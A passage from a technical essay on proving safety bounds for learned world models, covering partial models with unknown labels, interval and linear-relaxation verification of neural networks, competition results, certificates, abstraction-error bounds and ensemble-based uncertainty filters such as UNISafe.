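Once only one hypothesis is left, no other hypothesis can give a different prediction, so the learner never returns ⊥ again. It observes outcomes only after returning ⊥, so it never detects its later mistakes. The definition of KWIK even requires the learner to stop returning ⊥, because Li and colleagues specify that the bound on the number of ⊥s should hold when the truth is outside the class. The predictions need not be accurate in that case.

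A learner that checked every prediction would do better, because a fight with all three present would rule out every hypothesis and so prove the class wrong. But the owner would find out only from the fight, and the empty list of hypotheses wouldn't show what was missing.

The cautious action learner has the same weakness. If its list of facts doesn't include whether the floor is dry, it cannot keep "floor dry" as a precondition. After successful runs on dry floors, it will permit the same action on a wet one. The model does not mark the omission, and the safety proof does not cover it.

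In the Bayesian case, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth overall. Such a theory can fit ordinary trips very well and still be badly wrong about a rare accident. A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a predictor that outputs "noprediction" when the estimated harm from answering is too high. The paper's safety result is relative to the Bayesian posterior, not the real world, and it leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards.

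#### Weaker assumptions

One response is to drop the assumption that the class contains the truth. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) do this for KWIK in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, but learning can become much slower. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) reports a worse result for learners that see only one of several acceptable answers. Outside the favourable case, their excess errors can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with only two hypotheses.

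A learner can also use hypotheses that each allow several outcomes. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of predicting a car's motion without a theory of its driver. Each hypothesis lists the movements that physics allows, and the learner also predicts a set of movements. A prediction that excludes what actually happens is an *overconfidence* mistake, and one that includes something the true law forbids is an *underconfidence* mistake. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the best achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is constant, grows roughly like √N, or is proportional to N.

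Kosoy still assumes that one of the hypotheses is right, but a hypothesis can now be right without describing the driver. The mistake count is less suitable for safety, because it penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Suppose that under one hypothesis a parked car stays still, and under another it may stay still or roll. A learner that always allows for rolling is never overconfident, but if the first hypothesis is true, it is underconfident in every round. To keep the total low, it would have to predict that the car stays still and risk being wrong once. A safety verifier should accept the repeated underconfidence to avoid that risk.

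The model class may not even need to contain the truth. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) shows that a system can remain safe with a wrong model if the model's worst case is at least as bad as what really happens. A model that allows for forklifts at 20 km/h might protect a robot from a bicycle at 15 km/h, even though it contains no bicycles. But nobody can confirm that this condition holds for a hazard nobody has identified.

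### World models written as programs

Language models can now write world models as computer programs. This greatly enlarges the class of possible hypotheses, because a program can express almost any rule, including "Ana and Ben fight when they meet". But a typical system settles on one program, which gives a definite answer for every situation, even those the data do not cover. *Twin* (2026), a system for playing unknown games, acts only once its program reproduces every observed transition, but it plans optimistically about what it has not observed. Optimism helps a player find a way to win, but a safety check should be pessimistic about the unobserved cases.

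In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) tested whether a world model that matches its data perfectly can still put a player at a disadvantage. The experiment used a board game with an extra tiebreak rule, which decided 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program written without the rule could match every transition in a sample of random games, and it was right about at least 98 per cent of the states that its planner visited. But a player using such a model scored 40.4 per cent against an opponent with the true rules, while a player with the correct model scored 49.5 per cent.

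As with clean passes, the chance that N random games never trigger a rule is (1 − r)ᴺ, where r is the chance that one game triggers it. A sample of 30 games misses the tiebreak rule 47 per cent of the time, and a sample of 100 misses it 8 per cent of the time. Aguilar Martín also derives an upper limit on the undetected error in the part of the model that infers hidden information. At confidence 1 − δ, this limit is ln(1/δ)/N, which is about 3/N at 95 per cent. The limit applies only to games like those in the sample, but a good planner seeks out positions that random play almost never reaches.

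Choosing better tests helped more than adding random ones. In a second game, a faulty program passed 8,156 checks without an error and then lost every match. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent player, the test found four errors. This required a trusted player who already knew the true game, and a modeller of an unfamiliar environment does not have one.

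A learner could also keep several programs that fit the data and return ⊥ where they disagree, as the enumeration learner does. This would mark many gaps, but programs from the same source may all omit the same rule. In Aguilar Martín's tests, language models of two sizes encoded the rules they were given but failed to infer the missing one, even from examples that showed its effects. Programs written by such models would agree on the wrong answer, so the learner would not return ⊥.

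#### Revising the class itself

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) presents a system that can revise its own description of the world as it learns. The system plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with undisclosed rules and goals. It keeps an executable program, notes on unresolved ideas, and counts of what each action does to each type of object. If an action has m possible effects and has been tried n times, the estimated probability of an effect seen c times is (c + 1)/(m + n).

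If an action has two possible effects, the system assigns a probability of one half both when the action is untried and when it has worked five times out of ten. It distinguishes these cases by multiplying its uncertainty by the number of trials. An untried action needs testing. Mixed results mean that the model fails to distinguish two different situations, because these games are deterministic and the same action in the same situation must always have the same effect. The system then looks for a property that separates the two situations.

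With this method, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 of the 25 public games, and its score for efficiency relative to human players rose from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent. Without the counts, the score was about 20 points lower.

This method comes closer than the others to detecting an unmarked omission from data, but it depends on two features of the games. The games have no randomness, so mixed results prove that something is missing, whereas in a warehouse they might be due to chance. Players can also easily try untested actions. If a robot has only driven on dry floors, its results won't be mixed, and the counts won't show that the floor matters until it drives on a wet one.

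## Proving bounds on neural world models

A neural world model returns an answer for every input, so it has no ⊥ labels. It also has no list of states for a verifier to check one by one. One common kind, the *latent world model*, compresses observations such as camera images into vectors and predicts how those vectors change with the robot's actions. A verifier can still prove bounds on these predictions. For example, it might show that the predicted gap between a robot and a forklift never falls below two metres across a range of speeds and distances.

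Such a proof covers only the network's predictions. If the network learned from drivers who always brake, the real gap may be much smaller than predicted when a new driver doesn't brake. A safety case therefore needs separate support for the claims that the predictions stay within a limit and that they are accurate.

### Ranges instead of numbers

The simplest way to prove a bound on a network's output is *interval bound propagation*. The verifier replaces each input with a range and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each value the network computes. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a function such as *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

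An invented network predicts the gap between a robot and a forklift one second from now. Its inputs are the current gap d, in metres, and the robot's speed v, in metres per second.

| Part of the network | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| inputs | d and v | 4 to 5, and 1 to 2 |
| first neuron | ReLU(d − v) | 2 to 4 |
| second neuron | ReLU(v − 1) | 0 to 1 |
| predicted gap | first neuron + second neuron | 2 to 5 |

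The verdict depends on where the required gap lies relative to the last range:

| Required gap | Verdict from intervals | Correct verdict for this network |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1.5 m | true | true |
| at least 2.5 m | unknown | true |
| at least 3.5 m | unknown | false |
| at least 5.5 m | false | false |

For all these inputs, the network computes (d − v) + (v − 1), which is d − 1, so the prediction is between 3 and 4 metres. The intervals are wider because the calculation treats the speeds in the two neurons as unrelated. The same loss of precision makes "p or not p" unknown in a finite model. More observations of forklifts would not help, since the network's weights already determine the answer.

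In the third row, the verifier could find the right answer by trying only d = 4, where the prediction of 3 metres is a counterexample. Many tools therefore search for counterexamples before attempting a proof.

### Errors that grow with every prediction

A simple example of this loss is x − x, where x lies between −1 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives the range from −2 to 2. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, describe how this happens when the network copies x. The interval version of copying produces a box containing every pair of numbers between −1 and 1, including (1, −1), even though two copies of the same number are always equal.

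A world model makes this worse because it usually predicts many steps ahead, with each prediction serving as the input to the next. Suppose a model predicts that a robot's position turns by 45 degrees around a central point at each step:

new x = (x − y)/√2, new y = (x + y)/√2.

The robot starts in a square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Each step rotates the square by 45 degrees, but a verifier that stores only a range for x and a range for y has to enclose the rotated square in an upright box, which is √2 times as wide. At the next step, the verifier rotates that box and encloses it in another that is wider by the same factor. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, and after twenty it is 1,024 times as wide.

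If the units are metres, the predicted position never gets more than 1.41 metres from the centre. If the requirement is to stay within 2 metres of the centre, the intervals prove this for the first step, but the result is "unknown" from the second step onwards.

### What intervals cannot prove

Mirman and colleagues proved that there are limits to how far a developer can avoid the problem by choosing a network that suits intervals. They studied *robustness*, which means that a network gives the same classification for every input within some distance of a given point. For any network that classifies a certain simple set of three points on a line, there is a valid robustness requirement that interval analysis cannot prove. The result holds for ReLU networks of any size and shape. It covers requirements whose regions around the points can grow until they almost touch, so an interval proof may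 still be possible for smaller regions.

They proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced two units apart on a line, with labels that alternate between positive and negative, where each label must hold within a distance α of its point. No such network can pass an interval check on 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. For α = 0.5 that means nine points, even though neighbouring regions are a whole unit apart. Networks with one hidden layer can classify such points robustly, but interval checks cannot prove that they do.

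### Tighter bounds and case splits

A verifier can avoid much of this loss by keeping formulas instead of ranges. In the forklift example, it would carry d − v and v − 1 through the network, add them to get d − 1, and only then work out the range. It would also handle the rotation exactly, since the position after ten steps is still a weighted sum of the starting coordinates.

The difficulty is a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, because no single straight line describes it. A *linear relaxation* encloses it between two lines instead. Suppose a network computes a motor command

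y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

where x lies between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 0.5, and the safety limit is 0.6. The verifier can use these two facts:

- ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2.
- ReLU(x − 0.5) is never below the line a(x − 0.5), for any slope a between 0 and 1.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives an upper bound on y. With a = 0 that bound can be as high as 1, but with a = 0.5 it is 0.75 for every x. No other slope gives a lower maximum, so the verdict on the limit is still "unknown".

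*Branch and bound* settles the question by splitting the inputs into cases. If x is at most 0, both ReLUs are zero and so is y. If x is at least 0, the first ReLU is x, and choosing a = 1 gives a bound of x − (x − 0.5), which is 0.5. y is within the limit in both cases, so the verdict is true.

| Method | Proven upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| intervals | 1 |
| linear relaxation with the best slope | 0.75 |
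| linear relaxation after one split | 0.5 |

Each additional neuron with an undecided sign can double the number of cases. If a world model has five such neurons at each step, a ten-step prediction has fifty, and in the worst case the verifier must check 2⁵⁰ cases, more than a million billion. Good tools prune most of them early, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so some checks will run out of time.

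### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The annual competition for network verifiers shows what these methods can do. Each test consists of a network, a range of inputs, a requirement on the outputs and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150, which discourages guessing.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tests in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and left 6.2 per cent unsolved. α,β-CROWN optimizes the slopes of linear relaxations and combines them with branch and bound. A deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxations, without splitting the problem into cases, found 1,007 counterexamples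 but only 544 proofs. Splitting and other refinements therefore help more with proving safety than with finding counterexamples.

The number of parameters (the weights and similar values that training sets) is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Tests | Left unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| drone controller with learned dynamics | 275 | 80 | none |
| safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | none |
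| small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 38.5% |
| image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 20% |
| image generators with a second network that checks them | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 4.8% |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | none |

The shares also depend on how people chose the tests. For the vision transformers, the proposers had removed images on which an attack succeeded or a basic method found a proof. In a larger experiment without this filtering, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds for each property, about 5 per cent timed out.

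Those classifiers also show that making networks easier to verify can make them less accurate. Kaulen trained them so that a verifier could prove them robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one of them classified 83.5 per cent of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust to very small pixel changes for 66 per cent. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues reported that the best ordinary accuracy on the same images was above 95 per cent. A developer who trained a world model this way might get more proofs about a less accurate predictor, which would strengthen the first claim and weaken the second.

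#### Controllers and learned dynamics

In the tests closest to a world model, a network controls a physical system. The drone test also includes a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so the verifier can analyse the controller and its predicted effects together. Two tools settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and finding counterexamples in 12, while no other tool settled more than 11.2 per cent. Sound verification can therefore work on some learned dynamics, although this example has only six inputs and 275 parameters.

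The proofs apply to a ReLU network that imitates the drone. The network replaces the usual equations so that the tools do not have to handle functions such as sine and cosine. If the network is inaccurate when the drone tilts steeply, the controller could pass the test and still crash a real drone.

Another test comes closer to generative world models. A network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong about what a vehicle looks like at that distance.

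In a third test, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using generated images of the taxiway. Two of the generator's four inputs describe the aircraft's position and heading. The other two, which range from −0.8 to 0.8, account for changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 cases. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce from those inputs, so if it never produces snow, the proofs don't cover snow, and nothing marks the omission.

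#### The distance to generative world models

Current generative world models are much larger than VGGNet-16. Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates playable video, already had 11 billion parameters in 2024, about 80 times as many. The VGGNet-16 tests also involve only small changes to one image and a single pass through the network, whereas a world model has to predict many frames, taking into account every plausible action at each one.

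Even with a faster verifier, someone would have to define a collision in terms of pixels or latent vectors. They could train a second network to recognize collisions, as in the test with vehicle distances, but its mistakes would become part of the specification.

#### When the verifier is wrong

A few verdicts in the competition were wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools, including α,β-CROWN, had at least one incorrect or unsupported result. The organizers can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but they accept a claimed proof unless somebody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT returned proofs for all 200 cases, while the next-best tool returned 123. Nobody refuted ACT's results, but that is weaker evidence than a proof checked by an independent program. Ladner and colleagues name such independently checked proofs as a long-term goal.

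They will matter more as AI systems write the verifiers. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.8, to write a tool called Vibecheck in two months. It came second, settling 3,108 cases with no incorrect results.

The network in a proof also differs slightly from the network on a computer, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. When a prediction is extremely close to the limit, rounding can determine which side it falls on, so a safety case should leave a margin.

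### Certificates that avoid listing states

Some verifiers avoid both long chains of predictions and large tables of states by looking for a *certificate*, a function whose values prove that the requirement holds. In the rotation example, let B = x² + y², the squared distance from the centre. Three facts are enough:

- B is at most 2 everywhere in the starting square.
- A 45-degree turn never changes B.
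- B is more than 4 wherever the robot breaks the 2-metre limit.

The robot therefore stays within the limit forever, and the verifier only has to check one step. The same requirement could not be proved with intervals for two steps.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) presents such certificates as an alternative to finite abstractions, which often become too large. For example, dividing each of six continuous variables into 100 ranges produces an abstraction with a trillion cells. A certificate needs no grid, but someone has to find one that works.

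In Abate's approach, a neural network learns the certificate:

1. A learner trains the network on a finite set of sample states, penalizing it wherever it breaks one of the required conditions.
2. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole region, using a solver that can reason about real numbers.
3. If the solver finds a state where a condition fails, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again.
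4. If the solver proves that there is no such state, the certificate is valid.

The learner can make mistakes without invalidating the proof, because the verifier checks the learner's result. If no certificate is found, the verdict is "unknown", because the system may still be safe. Related certificates prove that a program eventually stops, or bound the probability of harm in a random system. The method can also produce a controller together with its certificate.

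The solver needs the model's full dynamics, and any error in them can make the proof wrong about the real robot. Suppose the real robot also drifts outwards by 1 per cent at each step, which the model leaves out. From a corner of the starting square, it would cross the 2-metre limit after 35 steps, despite a proof that it never would. A certificate with some slack is safer. If the robot instead moved 2 per cent inwards at each step in the model, an unmodelled 1 per cent outward drift would still leave the real robot moving inwards. But the engineer can rely on that slack only with a bound on the model's error.

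One variant uses statistics instead of the solver. Abate describes work by Rickard and colleagues that uses the training samples themselves to bound how often the certificate may fail. This scales better and works without a known model, but its guarantee is only probabilistic and depends on how the samples were collected.

### A small latent model with a measured error

A developer can also learn a latent model that is small enough for ordinary model checking. An encoder assigns each observation to one of a limited number of latent states, and the model gives the transition probabilities between them. Delgrange cites earlier work with Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez, published in 2022 and 2023, as evidence that it is possible to measure such a model's *abstraction error*, the difference between its behaviour and the environment's.

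A simple version of the bound shows what such a measurement can support. Suppose the robot's policy chooses actions from the latent state alone, and the latent state shows whether a collision has happened. For each real state, let the error be the total variation distance between the model's prediction of the next latent state and the true distribution. If L is the average error over the states that the robot visits during n steps, then

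real probability of a collision ≤ probability in the latent model + n × L.

The proof replaces the model's predictions with real transitions one step at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of a collision by at most the average error at that step.

If the model always predicts a single next state, its error is the chance that the prediction is wrong, so staff can estimate L by counting wrong predictions. They need about 15,000 independent steps to be 95 per cent sure that the true average error is at most one percentage point above the observed average. Long runs need much greater accuracy, because n × L grows with every step.

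This bound connects the two claims. A model checker computes the probability in the latent model, and data from the real system provide a limit on how far reality can depart from it.

#### Where an average gives no protection

Because L is an average over visited states, it can be small even if the model is badly wrong somewhere the robot seldom goes. Suppose a trip consists of one step, and the robot nearly always takes the corridor:

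| Route | Share of trips | Error there | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| shortcut | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

For this policy, L is 0.0015, so the real risk of a collision is at most 0.15 percentage points above the model's figure. But if the robot learns that the shortcut is faster and starts using it on every trip, L rises to 0.5, and a route the model predicts to be safe could end in a collision half the time.

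The average limits the error at a particular place to at most L divided by the share of visits to that place. This gives about 0.0015 for the corridor. For the shortcut it gives 1.5, which is useless because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The bound gives no information about a place the robot has never visited.

Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this with a per-step allowance, which requires the error to be small whatever has happened before. The average error is much easier to measure, but a guarantee based on it covers only the behaviour that produced the data.

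### Marking rarely visited regions as uncertified

Delgrange's 2026 agenda addresses this weakness. It describes current estimates of abstraction error as conservative and often static, because they assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. A learning agent violates both assumptions because it visits different parts of the environment each time its policy changes.

Delgrange proposes certificates that the agent updates as it gathers data. The agent would estimate the error locally and pass the result to the verifier and the planner. In the warehouse, the corridor could then stay certified while the verifier marked the shortcut as uncertified, whatever the model predicted there. This mark would serve the same purpose as a ⊥ label in a partial model.

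Local error could also limit how far ahead the agent plans. If a safety case allows two percentage points of model error, the bound n × L permits 20 steps where the error is 0.001 per step, but only two where it is 0.01. When the safety margin becomes too small, the verifier could reject a new policy, direct the agent to collect data, or refine the model.

The agenda builds partly on *safe policy improvement*, in which an agent keeps a set of world models that all fit its data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the old one in every model. Models that fit the data can still differ about an unobserved shortcut, so a policy that depends on the shortcut would fail the test. Delgrange notes that existing versions need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments, and that recent theory for deep learning has not yet produced practical algorithms that plan with the world model.

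Delgrange suggests that a language model could write a new world model for unfamiliar regions as a program. A verifier would check the program and return it with any counterexamples. These checks can find contradictions or violations of the specification, but only observations can show whether the program describes the warehouse correctly.

The proposal has not been tested experimentally, and it could fail if the encoder assigns the corridor and the shortcut to the same latent state because they look alike. That state has thousands of recorded visits, so a visit count would show good coverage and the verifier would certify the shortcut too. The agent has to detect unfamiliar observations before the encoder discards what distinguishes them.

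### Certifying one transition at a time

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes an even more local approach, certifying individual transitions in the model implied by an agent's choices. The paper first proves that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal will do badly on some sufficiently long goal. No single guarantee can therefore cover everything such an agent might do, but the agent may still predict particular steps accurately.

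Their test infers a probability from the agent's preferences. Suppose an action opens a gate with probability 0.72, and an auditor gives the agent goals that involve nine attempts:

1. Offer a choice between two goals, "exactly r successes" and "exactly r + 1 successes", starting with r = 0. The agent's first action shows which one it is pursuing.
2. Increase r by one and repeat, up to r = 8.
3. Find the first r at which the agent prefers the smaller number. For an agent that chooses perfectly, this is r = 7, because seven successes are more likely than eight.
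4. Estimate the probability as (r + 0.5)/10, which gives 0.75.
5. Certify the transition if the true probability lies in the range that the choices imply, here 0.7 to 0.8.

An agent that believed the gate opened half the time would switch at r = 4. Its choices would imply a range of 0.4 to 0.5, which excludes 0.72, so the transition would stay uncertified.

With n attempts and perfect choices, the error of the estimate is at most 1/(2(n + 1)), or 0.05 in this example. Lu and colleagues also allow the agent to fall short of the best possible success rate by a fraction δ, below one half. If p is the true probability, the error is then at most

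(1/(1 − 2δ)) × (1/(2(n + 1)) + δp(1 − p)).

For n = 100, they report a bound of 0.67 per cent, compared with 5.31 per cent from an earlier method.

The test used ten agents in a grid with 20 states and five actions. Each agent built its model from 4,000 random steps and assigned equal probabilities to all outcomes of any action it had never tried. As the goals became longer, the error on certified transitions fell, while the error on uncertified ones stayed high. The agents' models didn't record which probabilities were guesses, so the test recovered some of that information from outside the models.

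In a maze with 625 states, the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly optimal routes, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper.

Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions, because an agent's poor choice may come from bad planning instead of a bad model. They also prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour looks competent, so behaviour alone can't show which model is right.

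The test needs the true probability, or a reliable estimate of it, so it can't certify predictions about a gate that nobody has measured. It suits audits in a trusted simulator or a well-measured warehouse, where somebody already knows how often the gate opens and wants to check whether the agent has learned this. The theory also assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely. The 20-state grid already has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state to check, and a model that predicts video has no comparable list.

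## Estimating what a neural world model does not know

A neural world model's output does not show which predictions are guesses, and nobody has the true probabilities needed to audit a model that predicts camera images. Researchers therefore estimate a model's ignorance from indirect signs, such as how much several networks trained on the same data disagree. A high estimate can then be used in place of a ⊥ label, but unlike a label that a modeller enters by hand, it is a measurement and can be wrong.

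### A car that jumps out of danger

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) includes an example that shows why such an estimate is needed. A simulated car drives at constant speed and can only steer. It must stay out of a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the world model's training data contain no drives into the rectangle. In the model's prediction of such a drive, the car enters the rectangle and then suddenly appears somewhere safe outside it. A planner relying on this prediction would treat driving into the rectangle as safe.

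The model has learned to produce states like those in its training data. That data has no examples of a car inside the rectangle, so the model predicts a state that the data does include, such as a car on open ground.

The return to familiar states can also be gradual. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied latent models of four simulated tasks, including a running cheetah and a hopping robot. The predicted motion drifted from unfamiliar starting states towards patterns common in the training data, even where the simulated body would have moved differently. They base this on plots of the motion and call it an observation, not a definitive finding. Their measurements also showed that the models systematically predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator.

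Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found errors at three stages:

- Reading the image: the model reconstructs a maze it has never seen with the walls of a maze from its training data.
- Applying the action: the predicted future looks plausible but hardly depends on what the robot does.
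- Predicting many steps: in the game Pong, the ball jumps back into play after a point.

### How UNISafe works

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, treats a transition as dangerous if the model appears not to know where it leads. It needs recorded runs in which every moment has a label for whether a failure is visible. The method then has six steps:

1. Train a world model on the runs, together with a classifier ℓ that gives a negative value to latent states with a visible failure.
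2. Train an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current state and the action. They start from different random weights, and each predicts a mean and a variance.
3. Measure how much the networks disagree about a transition. Call this u.
4. Set a threshold ε for u, using runs held out from training.
5. Count a transition as a failure if ℓ is negative or u is above ε.
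6. Work out from which states the robot can still avoid both kinds of failure.

The measure in step 3 has to separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness. If an outcome is random, every network predicts a wide spread, however much data it had. UNISafe therefore takes the entropy (a measure of spread) of the networks' combined prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their separate predictions. Suppose two networks predict the gap between a robot and a forklift:

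| Mean predictions | Standard deviation of each | Disagreement u |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m and 4 m | 0.5 m | 0.68 |
| 2 m and 4 m | 4 m | 0.03 |
| 3 m and 3 m | 4 m | 0 |

The largest possible value for two networks is 0.69. In the second row, the two predictions overlap almost completely, so u is small even though the gap is very uncertain.

Step 6 is called *reachability analysis*. It gives each state a value

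V(z) = min( m(z), max over actions of V(next state) ),

where the margin m(z) is the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(ε − u), and κ is a positive scaling factor. V is the worst margin on the best route open to the robot. A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does, like a car too close to a wall to turn away. UNISafe learns V by trial and error inside the world model, so the result is only an approximation.

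Because V keeps the minimum, a single transition above the threshold rules out a route. If the ensemble disagrees about the car's jump out of the rectangle, the safe-looking states after the jump can't raise the value again. A detector that checks only the predicted states is much weaker, since those states look familiar. In one test with the car, such a detector accepted 44 per cent of the unsafe states, while UNISafe accepted 5 per cent.

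While the robot is running, the filter predicts the state that the robot's proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it switches to a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value.

### What the threshold guarantees

UNISafe sets ε by conformal prediction, a way to choose an error threshold from held-out data. In one experiment, Seo and colleagues held out 100 runs and found, for each run, the level of disagreement that 95 per cent of its transitions did not exceed. For a 95 per cent chance of covering a new run, they sorted these 100 levels and set ε to the 96th smallest, because 0.95 × 101 rounds up to 96. If the new run comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that at least 95 per cent of its transitions fall at or below ε.

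This limits how often the filter flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar, but it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar transitions the filter will catch. The same guarantee would hold if u came from a random number generator, and the filter would then miss about 95 per cent or more of unfamiliar transitions. Disagreement presumably does much better, but we can't use the calibration data to measure how much better, because they contain only familiar transitions.

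For a three-valued verifier, this means the threshold limits needless "unknown" verdicts. A safety case needs a limit on wrong "true" verdicts, and conformal prediction doesn't supply one here. The model can also mispredict a familiar transition, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge. They claim no formal guarantee for the filter as a whole.

Reducing false alarms also conflicts with catching unfamiliar transitions. Seo and colleagues could have set the threshold ε high enough that every transition in a familiar run stayed below it, which would have meant fewer false alarms. But they found that a threshold this high let too many unfamiliar transitions through.

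### Cars, blocks and a Jenga tower

The main baseline in the experiments is LatentSafe, an earlier filter that performs the same reachability analysis but counts only known failures. In one car test, the training data had 1,000 expert drives that stayed well clear of a circular obstacle and 50 random drives, some of which hit it. LatentSafe classified 30 per cent of unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe 5 per cent. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car pointing towards the obstacle, LatentSafe kept it safe 63 per cent of the time and UNISafe 82 per cent. Over all starting positions, the two filters hardly differed (98 and 97 per cent). UNISafe's advantage in classifying states also disappeared once the data included 500 random drives, because the model had seen enough failures to predict them.

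In the second task, a simulated robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 random starting conditions, the results were:

| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

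The last version had the fewest failures, but it left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. Even the standard version overrode 38 per cent of the robot's actions.

The third task used a real robot arm and a Jenga tower. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. The failure rate was 82 per cent with LatentSafe and 8 per cent with UNISafe. This is the paper's most impressive result, but every replayed sequence needed an intervention, so the test couldn't detect needless interventions.

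### When every network agrees on the wrong answer

The ensemble learns from the same data as the world model and can share its mistakes. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that uncertainty scores have the same blind spots as the model. The scores are fairly reliable where the model has had plenty of data, but much less reliable where data is scarce and a check matters most.

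In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives and then added a slippery patch that made the car go one and a half times as fast. The networks in UNISafe's ensemble had all learned the old speed, so they agreed on the wrong prediction. Their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed, so the ensemble did not mark the patch as something the world model had left out.

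Berger and colleagues tracked an ensemble of five networks over 50 predicted steps. From familiar states, prediction error grew while the networks' disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar states, although the predictions were still wrong. UNISafe handles the second pattern, because its minimum preserves the early peak in disagreement, but not the first, in which each step looks familiar and the errors add up.

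Hansen and Wang's evidence is more favourable to uncertainty scores. They tested three. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, re-encodes it and measures how far the state has moved. The second compares predictions made with different random seeds, and the third measures how unsettled the prediction is while the network computes it. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each score had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the actual error, after adjusting for how much was moving in the scene. But the sequences came from the 200 training tasks, so the result shows only that the scores can rank predictions within a known set of environments. That is easier than detecting a change in the environment, such as a floor becoming slippery.

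Liu and colleagues' own remedy is to bring in knowledge that the world model lacks. They split the question "is this prediction right?" into two parts, whether the predicted state is a plausible successor at all and whether the given action would lead to it. A network can learn the first from ordinary video without action labels, which is far more abundant than robot data. The second needs only the few features of the scene that the action affects. Their procedure is:

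1. A generator trained on video proposes several plausible future states.
2. An inverse model infers which action would lead to each one.
3. The world model predicts the result of that action.
4. The robot tries the action whose predicted result is furthest from the proposed state, and the outcome becomes training data.

Across nine simulated tasks, this doubled the world model's sample efficiency. Liu and colleagues use the check to choose training data, not to block actions, so its value as a safety filter is unknown. It might catch the teleporting car, since no steering command moves a car across the map in one step. The slippery patch would be harder to catch, because a somewhat faster car looks plausible.

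### Widening the margin after an error

Cao and Bansal's filter estimates uncertainty from the model's past prediction errors. After each step, it compares the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new camera image, and records the error. It then draws a ball around the next predicted state, with a radius meant to cover a chosen share of the recorded errors, and uses the lowest value of V in the ball. When predictions are accurate, the ball is small and the filter rarely intervenes.

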